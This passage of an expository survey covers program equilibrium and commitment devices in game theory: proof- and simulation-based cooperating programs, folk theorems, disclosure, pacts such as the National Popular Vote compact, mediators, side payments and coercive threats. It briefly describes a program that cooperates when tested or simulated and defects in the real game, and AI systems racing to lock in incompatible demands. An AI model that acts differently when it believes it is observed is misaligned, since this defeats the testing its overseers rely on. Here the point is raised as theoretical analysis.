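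The small ε also removes the ambiguity in "I will if you will". Suppose Row cooperates with probability *a* and Column with probability *b*. If their programs only copy each other, the only requirement is *a* = *b*, so any shared probability is possible. With ε, the requirements become *a* = ε + (1 − ε)*b* and *b* = ε + (1 − ε)*a*, and the only solution is *a* = *b* = 1.

The next table compares the average payoffs that each program earns for its owner, assuming a large enough *k* for the proof search.

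| Opponent | CliqueBot | Proof search | Simulation, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A copy with an added comment | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Always cooperates | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Always defects | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |

An agent that uses proof can also cooperate with one that uses simulation, so their programmers need not have chosen the same method. Suppose FairBot meets Oesterheld's program and looks for a proof that the program is certain to cooperate. The program is certain to cooperate if FairBot does, so FairBot cooperates if its own cooperation is provable. Löb's theorem applies again, and both cooperate.

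Simulation works only if the simulated program behaves as it would in the real game. If Column's program could distinguish the two, it would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. In Oesterheld's design, a program receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot use that input to detect a simulation.

With three players, the method may never stop. If each program simulates both of the others, each run can start two more. The probability *h* that the process ever stops satisfies *h* = ε + (1 − ε)*h*². With ε = 0.1, the relevant solution is 1/9, so the programs would run forever eight times out of nine. Cooper and colleagues fixed this by having each program draw a random number that sets how many levels of simulation it may use. It then gives the programs it simulates fewer levels, so every chain must end. Storing the results of earlier simulations keeps the average running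 time finite.

This design can sustain almost every outcome that text comparison can, but only if the programs share a source of random numbers. Cooper and colleagues show this with an example in which three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If one pirate defects alone, he gets 14 and the others get nothing, unless both others hire a lawyer, in which case everyone gets 9.

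Suppose one pirate's program defects three quarters of the time. Each of the other programs can detect this in at most three quarters of its own runs, and without shared random numbers the two detect it independently. So both hire the lawyer only 9/16 of the time, and the defecting pirate gets 10.75 on average instead of 10. Cooper and colleagues prove that no set of programs that rely only on simulation can sustain full cooperation in this game without shared random numbers. Programs that compare texts can, but they are more fragile.

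### Which payoffs conditional commitments make possible

The commitment folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues states that conditional commitments can sustain every feasible and individually rational outcome as an equilibrium in any two-player game with finitely many actions. An outcome is feasible if the players can produce its average payoffs by some mixture of their actions. It is individually rational if each player gets at least as much as it could secure when the other player was trying to keep the first player's payoff as low as possible. Zhu and colleagues explain that the commitments are voluntary, since each player may also play the original game without committing to anything.

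Cooper and colleagues give Tennenholtz's version for program games. This version allows any number of players, but only mixtures the players can produce by randomizing independently.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can always secure 1 by defecting, and the other player can hold it to 1 by defecting too. Suppose Row cooperates with probability *p* and Column with probability *q*. Their average payoffs are

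- Row: 1 + 2*q* − *p*
- Column: 1 + 2*p* − *q*.

Row gets at least 1 if *p* is no more than 2*q*, and Column gets at least 1 if *q* is no more than 2*p*. The theorem therefore permits every outcome in which neither player cooperates more than twice as often as the other. These outcomes form a region with four corners.

| Row cooperates | Column cooperates | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
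| Never | Never | 1 | 1 |
| Always | Half the time | 1 | 2.5 |
| Always | Always | 2 | 2 |
| Half the time | Always | 2.5 | 1 |

A pair of programs can sustain payoffs of 1 for Row and 2.5 for Column. Row's program cooperates if Column has submitted the other program in the pair, and otherwise defects. Column's program cooperates half the time if Row has submitted its program in the pair, and otherwise defects. A player that submits anything else gets at most 1, so Column would lose by switching and Row would gain nothing. If Column's program instead cooperates 55% of the time, Row gets 1.1, which gives it a positive reason to comply, and Column gets 2.45.

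The theorem strongly supports the claim that conditional commitments are more powerful than unconditional ones. It applies to all finite two-player games, whereas Dafoe and colleagues argued from a single game. Bade and colleagues, by contrast, found that when players can only restrict their own actions, they can almost never reach efficient outcomes.

In the duopoly from the previous section, each firm earns 18 if both produce 3, but Firm A could not bring this about by fixing its own output unconditionally. It can do so by binding itself to produce 3 if B produces 3, and 4 otherwise. B then earns 18 by producing 3 and at most 16 by producing anything else, so it produces 3. This cooperation harms the firms' customers, who pay a price of 6 instead of 4.

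The same power means that the theorem cannot predict what will happen. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because a program that always defects is a best response to another that always defects. Duclaux and colleagues show that every equilibrium without randomization in the original game remains an equilibrium in the program game. The players also prefer different cooperative outcomes. If each submits a text-comparing program for its preferred outcome, the programs will not match, and both players will get a payoff of 1.

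The outcome is less ambiguous when only Row can commit, because Column then picks its best response. But Row has no reason to offer an equal split. It can bind itself to cooperate with probability *s* if Column cooperates, and to defect otherwise. Column gets 2*s* by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates as long as *s* is more than ½. Row then gets 3 − *s*, so it does best by setting *s* just above ½, which gives it almost 2.5 and Column barely more than 1. The conditional commitment thus gets Column to cooperate, but it needn't produce the outcome of 2 each that is usually used to show how such commitments solve the Prisoner's Dilemma.

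In the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player ends up with less than the 1 they would get without commitments. In the duopoly, however, A can flood the market and drive the price to zero, so B is guaranteed a profit of only 0, although it would earn 16 if neither firm could commit. Conditional commitments can therefore sustain outcomes that leave one player worse off than no commitments would, because they support threats as well as promises.

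### The cost of disclosure

A player who relies on a conditional program has to reveal something about it to the other player. Duclaux and colleagues studied how much, using a model in which each program receives partial information about the other program instead of its full text. Suppose both players could replace any program they submit with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action they choose. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, in this case, equilibria in which players don't randomize their choice of program can produce only the equilibrium outcomes of the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection.

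This could happen if the players tested each other's programs on a fixed list of inputs. A program could cooperate on every input on the list and defect on the one it receives in the real game. The tests would help only if the program could not distinguish the real input from a test. However much is revealed about a program, the information therefore has to rule out a program that would behave differently in the real game. The theory also does not establish that more disclosure always helps, since a program may act differently when it receives different information. However, greater transparency did increase cooperation in Duclaux and colleagues' computer experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma.

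Disclosure can also harm the player who discloses. If a seller's program contains the lowest price the seller would accept, a buyer who reads the program can offer exactly that. The folk theorem of Kalai and colleagues does not address this problem, because it assumes that everyone already knows everyone's payoffs.

A buyer values a good at 10 and makes the seller a single offer. The good costs the seller either 2 or 8 to supply, with equal probability, and only the seller knows which. If the buyer offers 8, it always gets the good and earns 2. If it offers 2, it gets the good half the time and earns 8 when it does, for an average of 4. The buyer therefore offers 2, and a high-cost seller doesn't sell, although both could have gained from a price between 8 and 10.

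*A Folk Theorem for Bayesian Games with Commitment* (Forges, 2013) extends the commitment folk theorem to players with private information. The players can make conditional commitments, but an agreement must also give each of them a reason to report what they know truthfully. In the example, a low-cost seller could claim to have high costs. If the good is always to change hands, the buyer would therefore have to pay at least 8 in both cases, leaving it at most 2. The buyer would rather keep offering 2 and earn 4 on average.

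DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, let players prove what they know and make the disclosure conditional. The seller's program could reveal the true cost only to a buyer whose program is bound to pay 0.5 more than that cost. The buyer would then pay 2.5 or 8.5 and earn 4.5 on average, more than 4. The seller would earn 0.5 either way, and the good would always change hands. Revealing the cost unconditionally would gain the seller nothing, since the buyer would offer a price equal to the cost.

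DiGiovanni and Clifton proved a folk theorem for this setting and built programs that implement it, which Cooper and colleagues describe as a variant of Oesterheld's program. The programs follow the agreed strategy with probability ε, and otherwise simulate all the other players and punish any who depart from it. A shared randomization device makes every simulation stop at the same depth. The result applies only to private facts that a player can prove, such as a cost recorded in verifiable accounts.

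Someone who sells information has to let the buyer inspect it first, but the buyer then has no need to pay. *Conditional Recall* considers another conditional commitment, in which the buyer can bind itself to forget what it has seen if it decides not to buy. A software agent could do this on secure hardware that deletes the information and lets the seller verify the deletion.

### Learning agents and readable policies

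Unlike the short programs in these theorems, modern AI agents mostly learn their behaviour by adjusting large sets of numbers. *Parametric Open Source Games* (Todorov, ten Napel and Müller, 2026) develops a version of program equilibrium for such agents. In its simplest model, each player chooses a number. A player's probability of cooperating rises with its own number and with γ times the other player's number, where γ is called the coupling. If γ is zero, each player's behaviour depends only on its own number.

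Each player then repeatedly changes its number in whichever direction raises its own payoff. Todorov and colleagues show that, starting near the midpoint where both cooperate half the time, the players move towards cooperation if γ is greater than

γ* = (*T* + *P* − *R* − *S*) / (*R* + *T* − *P* − *S*).

Here *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector. With the payoffs 2, 1, 3 and 0, γ* is 2/4, or ½, the familiar threshold. A player that raises its number cooperates more, which lowers its payoff by 1 per unit of probability. It also makes the other player cooperate more, by γ times as much, which raises the first player's payoff by 2 per unit.

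The formula gives only the initial direction of learning, so Todorov and colleagues also tested whether either player could gain by leaving the point where learning ended. In their Prisoner's Dilemma with strong coupling, neither could. But the model takes the coupling as given, in effect assuming that the players already have a conditional commitment device. Neural networks that also had to learn the coupling, starting from zero, did not reliably find a cooperative one. Selfish learning can therefore lead to cooperation once each agent's behaviour depends strongly enough on the other's, but it may not create that dependence.

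Lin and colleagues address a different obstacle, that agents cannot interpret one another's neural networks. A network may have millions of parameters, and different sets of parameters can produce the same behaviour. Lin and colleagues therefore represent each agent's policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, as human-readable source code. A language model reads the opponent's code and writes a policy in response. It then revises that policy using the payoffs the policy earned and tests of whether the code runs. Lin and colleagues credit *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) with first using language models to put program equilibrium into practice.

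A language model can interpret code without a formal proof, so an added comment need not end cooperation. But it can also misread the code. By the calculation above, if the players' readings are wrong a quarter of the time or more, Column no longer gains by cooperating in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent can also respond to its opponent's code without committing to anything. If it always writes the best response to the code it reads, it will defect against a program that always defects and against one that always cooperates. It will cooperate only if the other program already makes its cooperation conditional.

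Lin and colleagues report good results in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together on a grid. Agents in these settings have much less reason to exploit each other than players in the Prisoner's Dilemma do, so the results mainly show that agents can use readable policies to coordinate.

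## What theory shows about commitments that need several parties' consent

Two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can also sign an agreement that obliges both to cooperate if both sign and leaves each free to choose if either refuses. If Column signs, Row gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing. If Column refuses, Row's signature has no effect and both defect. Signing is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse than refusing and sometimes better. The players need only a record of who has signed and a device that enforces cooperation if both sign. Neither has to read the other's program or wait for the other's move.

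### Joint pledges and contingent contracts

This agreement and Zhu and colleagues' joint plan are both joint pledges, which bind each party to a fixed action once all have accepted. A contingent contract also needs everyone's consent, but what it requires still depends on later actions or events. A defence treaty, for example, requires its members to fight only if someone attacks one of them.

Every multilateral commitment depends on the others' consent. A joint pledge has no other condition, so everyone's duty is fixed once the last party signs. In a contingent contract, the duty also depends on an event that may happen after everyone has signed, so a party that dislikes its duty has a reason to dispute whether the event has occurred. For example, a government that doesn't want to fight can deny that what happened to its ally was an attack.

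A joint pledge may be backed by a penalty that a party incurs only if it fails to act. The penalty is conditional, but the required action is still fixed.

How much a condition adds also depends on when the parties sign. If they already know all the payoffs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, they can agree on whichever combination of actions they like best, and further conditions gain them nothing. A condition becomes valuable when the best action depends on something the parties will learn only later.

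Governments that agree to share medical supplies are in this position. Suppose an epidemic will strike one of two countries, each with probability ½. Supplies from the other country are worth 6 to the stricken one and cost the sender 2. A pledge that named the sender in advance would name the wrong country half the time. Under a contract that requires whichever country escapes the epidemic to supply the other, each country gains an average of ½ × 6 − ½ × 2 = 2.

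The contract is also harder to enforce than a pledge with a named sender, because someone has to verify which country needs help.

Dafoe and colleagues' claim that conditions add power and difficulty therefore holds for multilateral commitments too. But conditions add power only if something relevant is still unknown when the parties sign, or if the agreement has to influence someone who hasn't signed, such as the potential attacker that a defence treaty is meant to deter.

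### When separate commitments amount to a pact

Dafoe and colleagues state without proof that a set of unilateral conditional commitments can be equivalent to a multilateral unconditional one. A short proof compares two arrangements among *n* parties. In the first, a pact obliges every party to act once all *n* have signed. In the second, each party can separately make the commitment "I will act if all the others have made this commitment."

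- If all *n* parties sign the pact, everyone must act. If all *n* make the separate commitment, every party's condition is met, so again everyone must act.
- If at least one party doesn't sign the pact, nobody has to act. If at least one party doesn't make the separate commitment, the condition fails for each party that did, so again nobody has to act.

The two arrangements impose the same duties whichever parties take part, so they lead to the same payoffs and have the same equilibria. The same is true of a pact that binds its signatories once there are *k* of them, if each party's separate commitment is "I will act if at least *k* − 1 others have made this commitment."

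The condition has to be whether the others have made the commitment, which the parties can settle before anyone acts. "I will act if all the others act" would bring back the circularity of mutual conditions, since everyone could keep such a promise by doing nothing.

The parties also have to use matching conditions. If A's commitment requires three participants and B's requires four, with three participants A must act but B need not. The equivalence covers only what the parties must do, not how firmly they are bound. A party to a contract usually cannot cancel it alone, and the others can sue if it tries, whereas a party that made its commitment alone may be able to cancel it without anyone's consent.

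### The National Popular Vote Interstate Compact

Dafoe and colleagues illustrate the equivalence with an agreement among US states. A presidential candidate needs the votes of 270 of the 538 electors to win. Nearly every state gives all its electors to the candidate who won the most votes in that state, so a candidate can become president with fewer votes nationwide than an opponent, as happened in 2000 and 2016. Under the agreement, each member state passes a law that gives its electors to the winner of the national popular vote, but these laws take effect only when the members together have at least 270 electors, enough to decide the election.

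The National Popular Vote compact will govern a presidential election if its members have at least 270 electors on 20 July of that year. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia have joined, and their 222 electors leave the compact 48 short, according to *One Plausible Path to Getting the Additional 48 Electoral Votes*, a status page from the campaign group National Popular Vote. Virginia joined most recently, when its governor signed the law in April 2026 (NPR, *Virginia joins a national effort*, 2026).

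In November 2026, Democrats won full control of the governments of Arizona, Michigan, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. National Popular Vote (2026) counts 61 electors in these five states, which would bring the compact's total to 283. According to Worcester's *After Midterm Wins, Democrats Eye Replacing Electoral College With Popular Vote* (2026), the most likely routes to 270 need Michigan, Pennsylvania and at least two of the other three. Support for joining is uncertain. The Los Angeles Times' *Democrats have gained control in more states* (2026) reported that Pennsylvania's governor favours a national popular vote, while Arizona's declined to say whether her state should join.

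The threshold protects states that join early. A state that gave its electors to the national winner on its own would sometimes overrule its own voters, usually without changing who became president. Under the compact, a state can pass the law years in advance and go on choosing its electors as before until enough others have joined. Because members have not yet had to change how they choose electors, a long list of them is weak evidence that they would comply when the national winner lost their state. Freedom Bunker's *The Electoral College May Be The Next Victim Of The 2026 Midterms* (2026) points out that Kamala Harris won every member state in 2024, while Donald Trump won the national vote. If the compact had been in force, its members would have had to give Trump all their electors.

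This example also shows that the compact is not quite the unconditional commitment that Dafoe and colleagues describe, because what each state must do after the compact takes effect still depends on who wins the national vote. A state is tempted to break its word only once it knows the result, so by the test of timing the compact is a contingent contract, even though one could call "follow the national vote" a single fixed action.

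The compact includes a rule meant to counter this temptation. A member may withdraw, but a withdrawal in the last six months of a president's term takes effect only after the next term has begun. The six months start on 20 July, which explains the deadline. Lawyers disagree about whether a court would enforce this rule against a state legislature that tried to take back its electors after an unwelcome result.

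They also disagree about whether the compact is constitutional. The New Republic's *Democrats Win Enough Seats Nationwide to End Electoral College* explains that the Constitution lets each state legislature decide how to appoint its electors but prohibits compacts between states without the consent of Congress. The US attorney general, Todd Blanche, said there was "no doubt" the Justice Department would challenge the compact, according to Worcester.

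Both disputes depend on whether courts treat the compact as an agreement or as a set of separate laws. If the laws are separate, the states may not need Congress's approval, but each legislature could presumably repeal its own law at any time. If they form an agreement, the withdrawal rule is more likely to bind, but Congress may have to approve the compact. Supporters reply that a compact can bind its members without Congress's approval if it doesn't encroach on federal power. Two arrangements that are equivalent in game theory may therefore differ in law on who must consent and who can leave.

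### How many signatures to require

A pact's founders have to decide how many signatures will bring it into force. Suppose each of three players has 1 unit, which it can keep or contribute to a public good. Each contribution returns 0.5 to every player, including the one who made it. Each player ends up with 1.5 if all contribute and 1 if nobody does. But a player loses 0.5 by contributing, whatever the others do, so without a pact nobody contributes.

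A pact now obliges its signatories to contribute once enough players have signed. The table shows what one player gets, depending on how many of the other two sign.

| Others who sign | Three signatures needed: sign | Three needed: stay out | Two signatures needed: sign | Two needed: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

If the pact needs three signatures, signing is weakly dominant. A player whose signature completes the pact gets 1.5 instead of 1, and in every other case signing makes no difference. If the pact needs only two signatures, signing is weakly dominated. When the other two players have signed, a player who stays out keeps its own unit and receives 1 from their contributions, for a total of 2 instead of the 1.5 it would get by signing. In every other case, signing leaves its payoff unchanged. Two players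 who sign without the third gain nothing, because each contributes 1 and gets 1 back.

A player gains from signing a pact only if the pact would fail without its signature. With four players and the same returns, a pact that needs three signatures can work. Each of the three signatories gets 1.5 and would get only 1 by leaving. The fourth player gets 2.5 by staying out and would get 2 by joining. Each player would therefore prefer to be the one who stays out, and if two of them wait for the others to sign, the pact fails.

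Requiring everyone's signature removes this problem but gives every player a veto. If each player signs with probability 0.95, independently of the others, a pact that needs every signature takes effect 86% of the time with three players, 36% with twenty and 8% with fifty. A player can also use its veto to bargain. In the three-player game, the last player to sign could demand up to 0.5 from each of the others without leaving them worse off than they would be with no pact.

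The National Popular Vote compact needs far fewer than all the states, but a state gains little by free-riding on it. Once the compact takes effect, its members' electors decide the election, so a state outside it benefits little from having kept its own electors. That state's voters count towards the national total whether or not it joins. The more serious obstacle is that some states expect to lose influence. Nevada's legislature voted to join in 2019, but the governor vetoed the bill because he thought a national vote would weaken smaller states, the Los Angeles Times reported.

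### Mediators

Players can also hand their decisions to a third party. Monderer and Tennenholtz (2006) define a mediator as a reliable entity that can ask agents for the right to play on their behalf and behaves in a way fixed in advance. The mediator cannot force agents to use it, since every agent can still play the game directly. Monderer and Tennenholtz developed the idea further in *Strong mediated equilibrium* (2009).

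Suppose a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma publishes a rule that it will cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Each player can now cooperate, defect or delegate.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects | Column delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
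| **Row delegates** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |

Delegating gives Row the same payoff as defecting if Column plays for itself, and 2 instead of 1 if Column delegates. It also gives Row a higher payoff than cooperating, whatever Column does. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant, and if both players delegate, both get 2. Mutual defection is still a Nash equilibrium because a player gains nothing by being the only one to delegate, but the player also loses nothing and so has no reason to avoid delegating.

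This mediator needs much less information than the programs in the previous section. It needs only a record of who has delegated, whereas FairBot has to prove something about how its opponent will behave. But the mediator treats everyone who hasn't delegated alike, so it defects even against a player who always cooperates without delegating, with whom FairBot would have cooperated.

Monderer and Tennenholtz were mainly interested in outcomes that no group of players would want to leave together. In the three-player public goods game, a mediator can achieve this by contributing for everyone if all three delegate and for nobody otherwise. If two players withdrew and contributed nothing, each would get 1 instead of 1.5. If only one of them contributed, the contributor would get 0.5 and the other would still get 1.5. So no pair can withdraw in a way that benefits both.

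Delegating to a mediator is a unilateral commitment by Dafoe and colleagues' definition, because Row can delegate without Column's consent and the mediator then acts for Row whatever Column decides. It is also conditional, because the mediator's action depends on whether Column has delegated too. Cooperation requires both players to delegate, and their two delegations again have the same result as a joint pledge.

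When only one player takes part, a player who signs a pact remains free because the pact never takes effect, but a player who delegates to a mediator is still bound by the mediator's choice. This makes no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a free player would defect anyway, but it can in the stag hunt. Suppose the mediator hunts stag if both hunters delegate and hare for a hunter who delegates alone. If Column hunts stag without delegating, a free Row could join it and get 4, but a Row that has delegated gets 3.

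### Promises of payment that each player makes alone

A player who would lose from an agreement may still accept it if the others pay. Many economists believe, following Ronald Coase, that parties who can bargain without cost and make binding contracts will reach an efficient outcome. Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, tested this belief in a two-stage model. All players first simultaneously promise payments that depend on the actions players take, then see all the promises and play the game. Each promise binds the player who made it, and nobody else has to agree.

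In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose each player promises to pay the other 1 if it defects while the other cooperates. The payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1, 2 |
| **Row defects** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |

Neither player can now gain by defecting, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the second stage. But either player could have made a different promise. For example, Row could have promised to pay Column for cooperating while Row defects. Without the payment, Column would get 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so Row would have to pay it at least 1. Row would then keep at most 3 − 1 = 2, which is no more than it gets from mutual cooperation.

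Let *R*, *P*, *T* and *S* stand for the same payoffs as before, which are 2, 1, 3 and 0 in the standard matrix. Row has to pay at least *P* − *S* to buy Column's cooperation, which leaves it with at most *T* − (*P* − *S*). It follows from Jackson and Wilkie's theorem for two-player games that promises can sustain mutual cooperation if and only if

*R* ≥ *T* + *S* − *P*.

The theorem covers equilibria in which the players do not randomize over their promises. The promises fail when *T* − *R* is greater than *P* − *S*, meaning that a player gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. In the standard matrix both gains are 1, so cooperation is only just an equilibrium. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator rose from 3 to 3.1, Row could get almost 2.1 by paying Column to cooperate and then defecting, and the cooperative promises would no longer be an equilibrium.

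Jackson and Wilkie give an example that fails by a wider margin. Each of two people can contribute one unit to a public good at a cost of 5. The first unit is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one contributes, the contributor gets −1 and the other gets 4. If neither does, both get 0. Here *T* + *S* − *P* is 3, which is more than the 2 each gets when both contribute.

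If each promised to pay the other 2 for contributing, both would be willing to contribute. But suppose Column makes this promise and Row instead promises to pay Column 1.1 for every unit that either of them contributes. Row is then unwilling to contribute, because it would have to pay Column for its own unit too, while the payment for Column's unit is just enough to make Column contribute alone. Row gets 4 − 1.1 = 2.9 and Column gets 0.1. Their total falls from 4 to 3, but Row is better off than with the cooperative promises. Column could do the same to Row, so the cooperative promises are not stable.

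The duopoly from the earlier sections fails too. The two firms can earn 36 together by restricting their output. But A could commit to an output of 7.2 by promising B a large sum if A produced any other amount, and pay B 5.76 to produce nothing. A would then keep 28.8. B could do the same. The firms cannot both get 28.8 out of 36, so at least one always prefers to make a different promise. Jackson and Wilkie note that this failure is good for the firms' customers.

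The results are much more favourable with three or more players, because players find it harder to undo one another's promises. Any outcome that leaves nobody worse off than some Nash equilibrium of the original game can then be an equilibrium, if the players make suitable promises. Suppose Row promises to pay Column a large sum *M* if Row takes a certain action. With two players, Column can cancel this by promising to pay *M* back. If Row promises *M* to each of two other players, Column would have to pay back 2*M* to cancel the promises, but would receive only *M*.

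Two players can get the same benefit by adding a third party with no stake in the game, such as someone who holds their deposits. Each player still makes its promise alone, which qualifies the case for requiring consent. But the result depends on the third party not colluding with either player, and on the players being able to promise large sums, possibly more than they own.

### Payments that need acceptance

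Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, looked for contracts that lead to efficiency with any number of players, even when no player can promise more than it has. He noted that Jackson and Wilkie let players make payments that the recipient cannot refuse. In his model, a payment takes effect only if the recipient has agreed to accept it.

A right to refuse payments is not enough by itself to secure mutual cooperation in the public goods example. Yamada first supposed that each player decides which payments to accept based on the actions taken, regardless of what the other has promised. For mutual cooperation to be an equilibrium, Column must be willing to accept a payment from Row when Row defects and Column cooperates, since otherwise Row would defect and keep 4. Row can exploit this by promising only 1.5 in that case and refusing all payments from Column. Defecting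 is then Row's best action whatever Column does, and Column cooperates because it gets 0.5 rather than 0. Row gets 2.5 instead of the 2 from mutual cooperation.

Cooperation becomes possible when acceptance depends on the offer. Suppose Row and Column each promise to pay 2 for defecting against a cooperator, and each accepts the other's payments only if the other has made exactly this promise. If Row offers 1.5 instead, Column rejects the payment. Column then no longer has a reason to cooperate with a defector, so Row cannot get a higher payoff than the 2 it would have received by keeping the agreed promise.

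Yamada proved that contracts of this kind can sustain efficient actions in any two-player game that has a Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomizes, if the agreed division gives each player at least as much as such an equilibrium does. For games with more than two players, he used contracts in which payments can also depend on whether everyone has accepted everyone else's contracts. These contracts also work when players have limited budgets, if no player ends up with a negative payoff.

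His remedy adds consent through another conditional commitment. Each player commits in advance to a rule for accepting offers that depends on what the other player has promised. Giving Column only the right to refuse money doesn't stop Row from replacing the agreement with one that suits Row better.

### Payments committed in small steps

*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) begins with a more direct form of consent. After the players promise payments, each votes to accept or cancel all the promises. If anyone votes to cancel, no promise holds and the players play the original game. Under this rule, they can reach any division of the highest possible total payoff that leaves each better off than in some equilibrium of the original game. But Geffner and colleagues consider the rule unrealistic because it lets one player cancel another's binding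 promise.

They therefore propose a procedure in which promises stay binding but remain small:

- Each player promises payments for any of the possible outcomes, up to a limit δ per outcome in each round. It can promise the money to another player or promise to destroy it.
- The promises become public and change the payoffs.
- The players vote on whether to hold another round, and continue only if all agree.
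- When anyone votes to stop, they play the game with all the promises made so far.

The limit prevents one player from transforming the game before the others can react. Geffner and colleagues show the danger with a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. If only Player 1 swerves, Player 1 gets 1 and Player 2 gets 2, the highest total available. If only Player 2 swerves, Player 1 gets 2 and Player 2 gets 0. If they collide, each loses 10. Player 1 can promise Player 2 a payment of 20 if Player 1 swerves and Player 2 goes straight. If Player 2 goes straight, Player 1 would then lose more by swerving than by colliding. Player 1 will therefore go straight whatever Player 2 does, so Player 2 swerves, and Player 1 gets 2 without paying anything. The promised payment has to be more than 11 to have this effect, so a small limit rules it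 out in any single round.

The procedure also makes cooperation possible in the public goods example, where Jackson and Wilkie's players fail to cooperate. Suppose the limit is 0.5. In each round, both players promise to destroy another 0.5 if they defect against a cooperator. After four rounds, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator has fallen from 4 to 2, so neither player gains by defecting, and both vote to stop and cooperate. If either player makes a different promise or votes to stop early, both defect and get 0.

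This threat is credible because mutual defection remains an equilibrium throughout. A player who cooperates with a defector gets −1 instead of 0, and a promise of 0.5 is too small to make up the difference. Row's earlier trick required Row to pay Column more than 1 at once. Row would now need a second or third round to complete the trick, and Column would have voted to stop.

Geffner and colleagues prove that the procedure works for any finite game with a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium, roughly one that survives small changes in the payoffs. If the limit is small enough, the players can reach any division of the highest possible total that gives each of them strictly more than that equilibrium does. If they can only destroy money and not pay one another, they can still reach any outcome that every player strictly prefers to the equilibrium, without destroying any of the money that outcome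 provides.

The restriction to non-degenerate equilibria matters, as another of their examples shows. Both players get 5 in equilibrium, but each is indifferent between its equilibrium action and another one. Player 1 can upset this equilibrium with its first promise, however low the limit, and then stop the process. The only equilibrium left gives Player 1 at least 9 and Player 2 only 2, so the power to make promises leaves Player 2 worse off.

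The procedure can also take many rounds, because a smaller limit requires more of them, and it doesn't guarantee cooperation. If Row expects Column to stop after the first round, Row cannot continue alone, and both defect as they would have without any promises. The players may also disagree about how to divide the gain, so Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a default, such as equal shares. They expect players with similar interests to avoid outcomes that are bad for everyone, but they do not prove this.

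## How the power to commit can cause conflict

A device that can enforce "if you cooperate, I will too" can also enforce "if you don't pay, I will hurt you". Suppose two farms on the same river each earn 10 a year. The upstream farmer can open her dam and flood her neighbour's fields, which would cost him 8 and cost her 3 in lost water. She demands 6 from him and threatens to open the dam if he refuses. He can safely ignore her, because once he has refused, she would earn 7 if she opened the dam and 10 if she left it shut.

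Now suppose she connects the dam to a machine that opens it at noon unless the money has arrived, and shows him the machine. Her payoff comes first in each cell.

| | He pays | He refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **She has made no commitment** | 16, 4 | 10, 10 |
| **She has installed the machine** | 16, 4 | 7, 2 |

He now gets 4 by paying and 2 by refusing, so he pays. She could have demanded any amount under 8. If the threat works, she loses nothing, because the dam stays shut. The machine's action has to be conditional on his refusal, because if the machine opened the dam whatever he did, he would have no reason to pay.

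Row's promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma works the same way, but it raises Column's payoff from 1 to 2, while the machine lowers the neighbour's from 10 to 4. Dafoe and colleagues warn that abilities useful for cooperation, such as commitment, are often useful for coercion too. They add that the two are hard to separate because cooperation often relies on coercion. For instance, a contract works partly because each party accepts punishment if it breaks the terms.

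The neighbour can protect himself by committing first. If he visibly binds himself never to pay, installing the machine would lower her income from 10 to 7, so she has no reason to do it. But if she installs the machine and he binds himself before either learns what the other has done, the dam opens, and she gets 7 and he gets 2.

### Chicken and incompatible commitments

Unconditional commitments can clash too. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use a version of Chicken with these payoffs:

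| | Other goes straight | Other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| **Goes straight** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| **Swerves** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A driver who visibly throws away his steering wheel gets 5, because the other driver would rather swerve and get 1 than collide and get −9. If both throw away their wheels at the same moment, they collide and each gets −9.

Without commitments, the game has an equilibrium in which each driver goes straight with probability 1/6. They collide in 2.8% of games, and each earns 2.67 on average. Now suppose that each driver can throw away his steering wheel just before the game, without seeing whether the other does. A driver who throws his away gets 5 if the other keeps his and −9 if the other throws his away too. A driver who keeps his wheel gets 1 if the other has thrown his away, and 2.67 on average if neither has.

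With these payoffs, deciding whether to commit is another game of Chicken. In its symmetric equilibrium, each driver commits with probability 7/37, or about 19%. The risk of collision rises to 5.4%, and each driver's average payoff falls to 2.35. The drivers could avoid this by agreeing which of them will commit, but each wants to be the one who does.

The Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that works on preventing conflict between powerful AI systems, gives a similar example. Two AI systems can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Both may lock in their demands before either learns that the demands are incompatible.

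### The commitment race

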